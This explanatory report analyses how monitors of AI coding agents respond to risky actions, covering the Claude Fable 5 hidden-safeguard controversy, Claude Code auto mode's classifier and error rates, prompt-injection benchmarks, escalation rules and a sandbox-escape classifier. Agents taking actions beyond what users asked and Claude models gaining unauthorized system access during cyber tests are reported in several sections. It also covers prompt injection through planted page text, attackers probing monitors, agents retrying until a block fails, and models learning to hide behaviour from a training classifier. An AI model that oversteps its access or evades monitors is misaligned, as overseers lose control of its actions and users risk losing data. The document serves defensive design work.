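The risks of hidden corrections became a public controversy in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The release included safeguards that made the model less helpful with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large language models. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). They would work by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

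Fable 5 handled three other categories of sensitive requests openly. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into another model, a weaker model answered it and the user received a notice. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement described these categories but not the hidden one.

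Anthropic said in the system card that it wanted to limit this kind of help because it worried about speeding up developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Its terms of service alone would not stop those most willing to break them. These reasons don't explain why the limit was secret, since an open refusal would also have limited the help. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reconstructs a possible argument for secrecy. Many automated attacks send a model slightly different prompts until one gets past its safeguards. An attacker can see from a refusal that an attempt failed, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognize as a failure.

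The same essay points out that if secrecy protects so well against probing, it is strange that Anthropic didn't also use it for cybersecurity, where misuse could be more dangerous. A reader replied that a determined state would learn to recognize the weakened answers, and that ordinary users would be the ones unsure whether their answers had been weakened. Another reader doubted that a state could learn this, since someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare the answers with.

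Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the limit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes AI researchers and policy experts who called the policy "appalling" and "secret sabotage". Some safety researchers hesitated to use the model at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguards. The measure was aimed at 0.03% of traffic, but it also made the model less useful to people whose requests it might never have affected.

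Within two days, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguards visible. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company kept the limit but would now tell users when it refused a request or sent it to a weaker model. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its detection. One possible explanation is that a visible safeguard has to cover more requests than a hidden one, because attackers can find its boundaries. Anthropic did not say this, and it might have needed broader detection for other reasons.

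Users can report false positives only when they know about them. One reader of the essay was switched to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader thought the weaker model did good work and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. If the safeguard is hidden, the developer loses the reports it needs to correct mistakes like this.

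The Fable case is only indirect evidence about edits, because its safeguards changed the model's answers to people, not an agent's tool calls. The safeguards were also meant to make the work worse, while a monitor usually edits an action so that the work can continue. But hidden edits by a monitor create a similar problem. When an agent fails, the user can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the monitor changed its command, and may stop trusting actions the monitor never touched.

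The argument about probing also applies to edits when an attacker controls the agent. A detailed explanation of each edit would help the attacker find a command that the monitor doesn't recognize. The monitor can reduce this risk by reporting what ran but not how it detected the problem, and by keeping the full reason in a log for the user. If even reporting what ran would reveal too much, the monitor should block the action. A block also gives the attacker some information, but it doesn't leave the user with a false account of what happened.

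### When an edit beats a block

An edit is better than a block only if the monitor can identify what the user wants. Moving `render_cache` to a holding area makes sense if the user wants to tidy the server and might regret losing the files. If the user is deleting the directory because it contains personal data that the group has promised to erase, the same move breaks that promise. The command is identical in both cases, and a monitor that can't distinguish them should return the call to the agent or ask the user.

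The monitor also needs a repair that is known to work. The earlier comparison favored edits over a wide range of probabilities, but it assumed that an edit removes nine-tenths of the harm. That is plausible for a tested procedure that copies the directory, confirms that the copy is complete and then deletes the original, but much less so for a command that another AI model has just made up. A monitor may also be unable to carry out a good repair. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor can't insert an action that requires a password it doesn't have. A monitor without access to the backup machine therefore can't add the missing copy.

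Finally, the monitor has to notify the agent of the change before the agent plans its next step, and keep a record the user can read. For the copied directory, one sentence giving the copy's location is enough. The agent can then report truthfully that it freed 310 gigabytes, and the colleague knows where to find her results.

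## Blocking an action, with or without ending the run

A monitor needs less information to block an action than to edit one. It only has to detect that the action shouldn't run, and the agent then looks for another way to do the task. When the monitor is wrong, the damage depends on how easily the agent can recover. Refusing a command may add one more pass through the agent's loop, but ending the run also prevents the agent from finishing the task.

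### How auto mode decides what to block

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used blocking monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers. It replaces approval prompts that users accepted 93% of the time. In August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while runs without a user present still started in manual mode.

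Most calls never reach the model that does the blocking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which ones skip it.

| Kind of call | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Runs | It can't change anything |
| A command the user has specifically allowed, such as a code formatter | Runs | The user has already approved it |
| Writing files inside the project directory | Runs | The user can review the change with version control |
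| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting another agent, changes outside the project | Goes to the model | It could do real damage |

A rule that exempts one narrow command from the model's review may also let through a destructive argument that the user didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the model regardless of such rules. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands.

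The model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the same model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

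The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations might persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe, and text planted in a web page might influence both the agent and the classifier. When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it caught the most such actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

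On the shared server, `rm -rf /data/shared/render_cache` would go to the classifier because it is a shell command. The classifier wouldn't receive the directory listing, so it would have no evidence that two colleagues had changed files there this morning. Its input would show that the user had asked for 200 gigabytes of space and had never mentioned this directory. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, so it would probably block the deletion. If the user had named the directory, it would probably allow the deletion, even if the user was mistaken about what was inside. The classifier therefore relies heavily on consent, which is easier to check than harm, although an action the user consented to can still do harm.

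Anthropic divides the rules into hard and soft ones. Hard rules block an action even if the user asks for it, while soft rules can be overridden by an exception or an explicit request. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outsiders. Overwriting a shared code history (a force push) falls under a soft rule. A request to force-push a particular branch permits it, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

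After a block, the agent gets the reason as the result of its call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. It can keep working, but auto mode stops it after repeated denials. The classifier judges what a command would do rather than how the agent wrote it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents, so it should be harder to evade than a search for `rm -rf`. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the call, which it doesn't do when a hook crashes.

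### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

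The reasoning stage removes about 19 of every 20 false positives, but it also approves some harmful actions that the filter had caught. It is therefore worth having only if harmful calls are rare enough. Suppose a wrong block wastes 10 minutes and a missed harm wastes 1,000. By the expected-loss method, the reasoning stage is worth having if fewer than about one call in 130 is harmful, which is probably true of ordinary programming. The case for it is weaker when agents can recover from blocks more easily. If a wrong block wastes only one minute because the agent finds another route, the limit falls to about one in 1,300.

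The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test built around ambiguous instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't, such as which branches to delete or which job to cancel. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%. Part of the problem was that the agent could do damage by editing project files, and the classifier never checks those edits. The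 researchers chose hard cases on purpose, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. But one of their four task types, clearing out old files, is very close to the task on the shared server.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases only auto mode stopped the command, and in six only the tester did. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. The 11% that auto mode missed also can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, because the 52 real commands behind that figure often weren't obviously dangerous.

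The same article reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the shared examples. Among attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

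Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is harder to interpret than the previous one because users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

Some of the added information indicates how much harm a mistake would do. The classifier now receives a code repository's status before a command that could discard unsaved changes, so it can consider whether there are any to lose. A similar check on the shared server would show whether a backup of `render_cache` existed.

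### Why it warns about content and blocks actions

Auto mode treats what the agent reads differently from the actions it takes. A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool output for planted instructions. If the detector finds something suspicious, the agent can still read the material, but with an added warning to distrust it and return to the user's request.

Reading a page changes nothing outside the conversation, and the page may contain information the agent needs along with the attacker's text. If the detector discarded every suspicious page, the agent would lose that information with each false positive. A warning does much less harm, and a missed attack can still fail later, because the agent has to propose a harmful action before the attacker gains anything. The classifier then evaluates that action without having read the page. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous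 actions, and for all four it blocks the action itself.

The same division appears when one agent hands work to another. The classifier can deny the handoff, since the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's own. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. It doesn't withhold them because someone may still need them, and it also checks any later action based on them.

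The combined effect of the detector and the classifier is hard to determine. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of them.

### Blocking compared with ending the run

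A low false-positive rate can still ruin a long task if each false positive ends the run. At a rate of 0.4% per call, and assuming that errors are independent, a run of 100 acceptable calls has a 33% chance of at least one false positive, and a run of 300 has a 70% chance. Most of the 300-call runs would therefore never finish if the monitor ended the run each time, whereas if it only blocked the call, the agent would have to find another route about once per run. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting the agent continue.

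Mou and colleagues compared sending feedback to the agent with ending the run when a guard model raised an alarm, using the same guard model for both. They tested both responses on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. Some ASB attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's request (direct), and others hid it in material the agent read (indirect).

| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded: no guard / feedback / end run | User's tasks completed: no guard / feedback / end run |
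|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 1.2% / 1.0% | 26.9% / 42.8% / 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3% / 6.8% / 5.5% | 12.5% / 18.9% / 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0% / 6.2% / 5.5% | 48.0% / 49.0% / 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 1.8% / 1.1% | 42.6% / 42.7% / 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.3% / 7.3% / 5.8% | 18.8% / 30.0% / 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.5% / 7.0% / 6.5% | 52.3% / 58.1% / 50.0% |

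Across the tests, feedback reduced harmful calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under attack by about 10%. Ending the run always stopped slightly more attacks than feedback did, but fewer legitimate tasks were completed. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, ending the run meant about 100 fewer completed tasks for each additional attack it stopped. On the indirect ASB attacks, it meant three or four fewer. Giving up four tasks is well worth it to stop an attack that would have stolen a company's passwords, and giving up 100 might be too. The differences in attack success are small enough that some may be due to chance.

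The advantage of feedback depends on the guard. When Mou and colleagues put two other guard models into the same feedback arrangement, GPT-4o completed only 24.9% and 22.4% of its AgentDojo tasks, fewer than with no guard. One of these guards caught 97% of unsafe calls in a separate test but raised many false alarms. A good result with one agent may also not carry over to another. In the later test by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-32B finished almost none of its tasks with Mou and colleagues' own guard.

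The detail in the guard's feedback also matters. With Qwen2.5-14B, 7.0% of the indirect ASB attacks succeeded when the agent received the guard's full analysis, compared with 26.0% when it received only a safety rating. The full analysis also raised task completion from 52.5% to 58.1%. The effect is much larger than the one Sankar and colleagues found for explained refusals in customer service, perhaps because an agent under attack has to learn which of its instructions came from the attacker.

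*AgentLTL* tested the responses on rules about procedure, such as calling tools in the right order or the right number of times. Seven models worked through artificial arithmetic tasks that needed up to 50 calls. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the monitor refused a violating call and explained why, but allowed the call if the agent immediately repeated it. This report classes that as a warning, because the agent can still make the call. In the other setting, the monitor refused violating calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

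The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed, and accuracy is the share of final answers that were correct. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Compliance: none / warn / end run | Accuracy: none / warn / end run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 / 71.7 / 62.3 | 32.5 / 30.0 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 / 96.1 / 87.7 | 50.8 / 91.1 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 / 82.9 / 79.9 | 43.3 / 40.3 / 41.9 |
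| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 / 86.7 / 53.0 | 55.6 / 78.6 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 / 89.6 / 93.7 | 98.9 / 84.2 / 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 / 82.3 / 73.9 | 94.4 / 71.1 / 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 / 89.1 / 72.4 | 82.8 / 76.7 / 59.7 |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run gave the lowest compliance for three of them, though the paper's text reports four. It also lowered every model's accuracy, with the average falling from 65% without enforcement to 52%. This is partly due to the scoring. A run that stops early can't complete the remaining steps, so it breaks the rules that require them, and the score gives no credit for harm that stopping might have prevented.

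Warnings improved accuracy less than they improved compliance. Accuracy rose for only two models, which account for the entire average gain of two points. Without warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but often ignored the prescribed order. When the monitor warned it about its shortcuts, it followed the rules more closely but got only 71% right. That loss may be acceptable if the order matters for safety, as when a doctor has to check for allergies before prescribing, but if the order is only somebody's preference, the monitor has made a good agent worse.

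Agents repeated the identical call after only about 2.4% of warnings. The rate ranged from 0.16% for warnings about taking the wrong branch of a procedure to 4.08% for warnings about wrong arguments. These rates exclude cases where an agent changed as little as one character and broke the same rule again. Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 of the roughly 135,000 warnings by making many calls that broke the rules in new ways.

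Many monitors block an action but allow a few attempts before ending the run. *OSGuard* allows two revisions after a refusal. Its 45 computer tasks contained traps, such as a request to clear YouTube history on a machine where other browsing history had to be kept. Without the guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the guard, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and ended two others, one of which would have succeeded safely without it.

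Better handling of refusals would have changed little there, because the guard rarely flagged actions at the right moment. It classified about 80% of actions correctly across the whole benchmark, but no guard model tested exceeded 57% on actions from the tasks with traps.

When a single call looks suspicious, blocking it without ending the run is usually better, since the agent can often still finish the task. Ending the run makes more sense when there is reason to distrust everything the agent might do next. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, each blocked call gives the agent another chance to find something the monitor misses, and the user probably doesn't want any further work from it.

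### When a block causes harm

Blocking a good action can cause harm if the agent is halfway through a task. The formulas so far have assumed that it only wastes time. Suppose the agent on the shared server copies `render_cache` to another machine, deletes the original, and then proposes to create a link at the old location so that the colleague's programs can still find her files. If the monitor blocks the link, her overnight job fails. If it had blocked the deletion instead, she would have had two copies.

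*AgentLTL* lists as a limitation that blocking a call that has already had some effect, or ending a run partway through a multi-step transaction, can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Its tests couldn't measure this damage because the arithmetic tools they used had no lasting effects to undo.

If an interruption leaves a mess that takes m minutes to clean up, the expected loss from a block in the earlier comparison rises from (1 − p)B to (1 − p)B + m. On the server without a backup, with p at 0.1, the expected loss is nine minutes for a block before cleanup and 12.7 minutes for an edit, so the edit is better if cleanup takes more than 3.7 minutes. Cleanup usually takes longer when the monitor ends the run than when it only blocks the action, because the agent can't go back and do it.

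Databases avoid half-finished changes by grouping steps into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. An agent that works across a file server, an email account and a payment service usually has no such protection. A monitor can help by checking the whole plan before the first step that changes anything, as NEXUS does, and by allowing steps that restore a consistent state even after it has blocked the task.

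A block can also do harm when the task is urgent. If a wrong block lets the shared disk fill up at 3 a.m., a simulation that has been writing to it for two days may crash. Suppose the loss from a wrong block is then 1,000, the same as the loss of the colleague's files. A monitor that can only allow or block should then block when the probability that the action is harmful exceeds 50%, instead of the 1% that applied when a wrong block wasted 10 minutes.

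### A prescribing alert that worked too well

A hospital trial shows that a block can meet its goal and still cause trouble. Strom and Schinnar, who published the trial with colleagues in 2010, describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that combines trimethoprim with a sulfa drug. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

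The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors in training and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed the drugs together, which was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy, or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert "nearly hard-stop".

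The computer blocked 194 orders. In 57% of these cases the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also checked each month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and they found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The refused orders involved 52 patients, so the alert disrupted treatment for about one in 13.

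The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early, although before the trial it had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, so the board acted on the risk of injury rather than a known injury. The researchers also didn't know how much bleeding the alert had prevented, because they hadn't reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the alert did more good than harm.

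If the researchers had counted only the orders that clinicians dropped, they would have reported a clear success. A developer can make the same mistake by counting only the harmful calls that a monitor stops. The developer also has to count acceptable actions that the agent never took, or completed too late to be useful.

The trial also suggests that a way to override a block may not be enough. The clinicians could phone a pharmacist, but some patients who needed treatment still got it late. In auto mode, a user can mark a refused action for another try, or tell the agent to go ahead if only a soft rule blocks it. Nobody is there to do that during an overnight run, so the developer needs to decide beforehand who will be told about a refused action, and how soon.

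## Escalating when violations repeat

After a monitor blocks an action, the agent may try again. On real commands, auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions. At that rate, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the monitor's misses are independent. Escalation can limit the number of attempts. Developers have to write the escalation rules into software, whereas regulators often leave such details to an inspector's judgment.

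### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule must define what it counts, over what scope, when the count resets, what response comes next, and which acts skip the lower steps. Existing rules differ on all five points.

Auto mode counts the classifier's blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for Codex, where a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another classifier, which monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and reacts to the first one. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that corrects agents as they retry failed tasks, uses a much gentler rule.

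| Rule | What it counts | Scope and reset | Next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocks | One session. An allowed action clears the consecutive count but not the total. | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, a person decides |
| Codex | Denials | One turn, meaning the work on one user message. Anything but a denial clears the consecutive count, and only the last 50 reviews count toward the other limit. | After 3 in a row or 10 in 50, the turn ends |
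| Escape classifier | Nothing, since one attempt is enough | None | Block the action, end the task and alert a person |
| AgentTether | Repeated calls, drift from the task and unfinished corrections | One run, with a waiting period between interventions | A reminder to the agent |

NEXUS counts violations within a single plan. *AgentLTL* gives each rule a severity, which determines whether the run ends at the first violation or only after a set number of blocked attempts.

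An escalation rule can be useless if it counts the wrong thing. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a monitor that ended long runs on the assumption that they had gone wrong. When the developers checked, 97.4% of tasks that went past 15 steps had succeeded, so they turned the rule off. They kept a warning for agents that explore many times in a row without making progress, which is a better sign of trouble than a long run.

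An escalation rule also shouldn't count refusals that aren't judgments about the action. Sometimes a separate safety check stops the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode from processing a conversation. Claude Code then denies the action, but Anthropic no longer counts that denial toward either limit. Codex likewise tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

### Consecutive and total limits

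A consecutive limit catches an agent that keeps trying the same thing, but one harmless command between attempts resets the count to zero, so an agent can easily avoid the limit, even by accident. The total limit in Anthropic's auto mode covers this case because that count resets only when it reaches 20.

A total that never decreases has the opposite problem in long sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a well-behaved agent gets about 20 false blocks in 5,000 actions, enough to trigger a handover to the user. Codex's limit of ten denials in the last 50 reviews avoids this because old denials drop out of the window. But an agent that is denied once in every six reviews never has more than nine denials in the window, so it could continue indefinitely.

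A developer can also let the count fade. Suppose each block adds one point, and points lose half their value every 500 actions. An agent with a 0.4% block rate levels off at about 2.9 points, however long it works. One with a 5% block rate heads toward 36 and would pass a limit of 20 after roughly 580 actions. The fading score mainly reflects how often the monitor blocks an agent, whereas a permanent total also penalizes the good agent for working longer.

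### When the monitor is the stubborn one

Three blocks in a row would be strong evidence against an agent if the monitor's errors were independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the monitor would wrongly block about four of every 1,000 acceptable actions, but the chance of it blocking any particular three would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million.

False blocks are unlikely to be independent, because an agent often responds to one by trying something similar. If the classifier lacks the information that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it may block the first upload, then a retry with a different command, then a third attempt. If q is the chance that it blocks each retry, the expected number of false escalations per 1,000 acceptable actions is 4 × q × q.

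| Chance that a retry is blocked | False escalations per 1,000 acceptable actions |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent errors) | 0.00006 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 2.6 |

At 50%, about one false escalation occurs per 1,000 actions, more than 15,000 times as many as with independent errors. This estimate treats the four false blocks per 1,000 actions as separate first attempts. If the measured 0.4% already includes blocked retries, the estimate falls to about 0.6 false escalations per 1,000 actions.

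No published test measures q directly. The closest evidence is in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use. The reviewer checked 720 actions and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. An agent that asks after one denial never reaches a limit of three, so q could be well below 50% for Codex. But seven denials are too few to be sure, and some of them were presumably correct.

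Now suppose that, along with the 1,000 acceptable actions, the agent makes one harmful attempt and repeats it until the monitor escalates. If q is 50%, half of the escalations will be false even if the monitor catches the harmful attempt every time. Anthropic similarly says in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. It advises users to report false positives or have an administrator list the systems the classifier should trust.

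After repeated blocks, the next step should therefore be to get new information. If the monitor only becomes stricter, it restricts the agent further because of the monitor's mistake. A person can say whether the company owns the storage server, and a second model could look it up.

### Handing over to a person

Asking a person works only if the person pays attention. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Escalation can therefore move a decision from an automated reviewer that catches most dangerous commands to a person who approves most of them.

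The comparison is somewhat unfair to the person. Auto mode rarely shows prompts, so its users should be less tired of them, and they know what they want done. A prompt could also help by stating that the monitor has refused the action three times and why. On the shared server, "The agent wants to run `rm -rf /data/shared/render_cache`" is easy to approve without checking. If the prompt adds that the user never named this directory and that two colleagues changed files there today, the user has a reason to check.

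Often nobody is available to answer a permission prompt. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, an unattended run that reached either limit ended. By September, Anthropic had changed this. The blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working unless the developer has connected a tool that can answer permission prompts. The change makes sense if most repeated blocks are mistaken, since the agent may be able to finish the rest of its task. But it also means that reaching a limit has no further effect when nobody is watching. A developer who wants a stricter rule has to add it, for instance with a hook that counts denials and stops the run.

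Claude Code stops an unattended run with an error if Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions and returns no verdict for ten responses in a row.

### Reminding before escalating

An agent may repeat a mistake because it has lost track of what it was told, not because it is defiant or the monitor is wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated customer-service tasks. After an agent failed a task, their system diagnosed the failure and gave the agent instructions for the next attempt. Agents were following the instructions in 99% of runs right after receiving them, but in only 71% by the fifth tool call and about half by the 13th.

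AgentTether therefore also monitors the new attempt. After each tool result and each text response, it checks whether the agent is repeating an identical call, drifting from the task or failing to make a correction. It allows less drift when the proposed action is destructive than when the agent is only gathering information, and it averages recent steps so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger it.

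Before intervening, AgentTether requires specific evidence of a problem, waits a set interval after its last intervention and chooses the least disruptive response. Usually it adds a note to the tool's result. If the agent is about to end the run too early, it sends a message in the user's place, which is harder to ignore. It gives at most three reminders per run about unfinished corrections, and AgentTether stops intervening once the agent has made every correction.

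The hardest set was 83 banking tasks that the agent had initially failed. Within three retries, the agent completed 39 of them with instructions alone and 49 with supervision added. Supervision rescued 13 tasks that otherwise failed, but caused three to fail that otherwise succeeded. On 14 airline tasks, it rescued two and caused two to fail. Even gentle interventions can therefore do harm, which is a reason to space them out.

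With supervision, most of the benefit came from the first retry, which fixed 36 of the 83 banking tasks. The next two together fixed 13 of the remaining 47. The agent retried whole tasks rather than single blocked actions, and most of the failures were mistakes in procedure. Still, the pattern suggests giving one or two reminders and then trying something different.

### Small violations over many sessions

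Suppose a cleanup agent on the shared server deletes 5 gigabytes from `render_cache` every night, until all 310 gigabytes are gone after 62 nights. Each deletion looks minor, so a monitor that keeps no record of earlier nights would never escalate.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) identifies a general weakness of guardrails, which usually judge each message without any record of earlier sessions or of other agents working alongside. Harm that builds up over several actions is harder to catch even within one session. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a monitor caught 95.0% of violations contained in a single action but 86.2% of those that arose from several permitted ones. People also wrongly approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations when the approval screen stated the consequences of an action, and 29 of 80 with the study's other interface.

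One solution is to combine weak evidence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a risk score that builds up over a conversation. Once the score passes a threshold, the system first warns the user and asks what they intend, then requires extra confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model and finally ends the session. Combining evidence across accounts can also help. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) detected misuse spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. An earlier version raised too many false alarms because it kept ambiguous cases in memory too long, so old suspicions have to expire.

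A monitor should keep counting past harm even as it gives old suspicious behavior less weight. A suspicious command from last month is weak evidence about tonight's run, but the files deleted last month are still gone. The monitor on the shared server could give the agent's suspicious commands less weight over time while keeping a permanent total of what agents have deleted from each directory. If it required approval once a directory's total passed 50 gigabytes, it would stop the cleanup agent on the 11th night, even if no single deletion looked suspicious.

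### Agents that keep no memory between runs

Many agents start each run with no memory of the last one, so a warning in one run has no effect on the next. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) addresses this with rules for agents that contribute to a shared knowledge base. Sanctions rise from warnings to limits on activity, suspension and a ban, with serious abuse counting for more than a bad contribution. The sanctions are supposed to deter agents that have memory and attentive operators, but they only contain the damage from other agents. At the higher levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the cause and restart it.

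The monitor or the operator has to keep a record of violations, and the best way to group them depends on what persists from one run to the next. Suppose a faulty line in a shared instruction file leads ten agents to attempt one forbidden deletion each. Counting by session would show only one violation per agent, but counting by instruction file would show all ten and lead the operator to the faulty line. If the violations began with a new version of the model, the developer should count by version. Counting by user is riskier, because a user whose systems are unfamiliar to the classifier will accumulate false blocks.

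### Returning to milder responses

A monitor also needs a way to relax its restrictions. Polluting plants had a reason to clean up partly because regulators would then treat them more leniently. An agent without memory can't respond to that incentive, but de-escalation still matters because the reason for the restrictions may no longer apply. If the monitor escalated because of text planted in a web page, it should apply the ordinary rules to a new run that never opens the page. If the cause was the instruction file, restarting the agent won't fix the problem, and the restrictions should stay until someone corrects the file.

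In auto mode, the classifier takes over again once the user approves the action that prompted the handover. In OpenAI's Codex, the user's approval after a denial covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This narrower approval is safer when a user may have clicked without reading. But a monitor that lacks context will block the next similar action too, so the lasting remedy is to correct its information.

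### When to start at the top

Blocking a severely harmful action is enough to prevent the harm, so severity alone doesn't justify ending a run at the first violation. The case for ending it immediately is clearest when the agent attempts something that would stop the monitor from warning, editing or blocking, such as escaping the sandbox, switching off logging or changing its own permissions. If the monitor misses a second attempt, it may be unable to check later actions.

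Anthropic built its escape classifier after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In three of the incidents, a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The classifier checks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Unexpected internet access may not be the agent's fault, but ending the task is still sensible because the environment is unsafe for any agent. A false alarm also does little harm during testing. Evaluators often run the same test hundreds or thousands of times, so losing one run matters much less than losing a customer's half-finished work.

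Anthropic has asked outside organizations that test its models with reduced safeguards to follow a similar rule, ending the exercise and alerting a person whenever a run goes beyond its stated scope. For training, Anthropic built a modified version of the classifier so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it. Any strict response used in training carries this risk, because a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding what it does.

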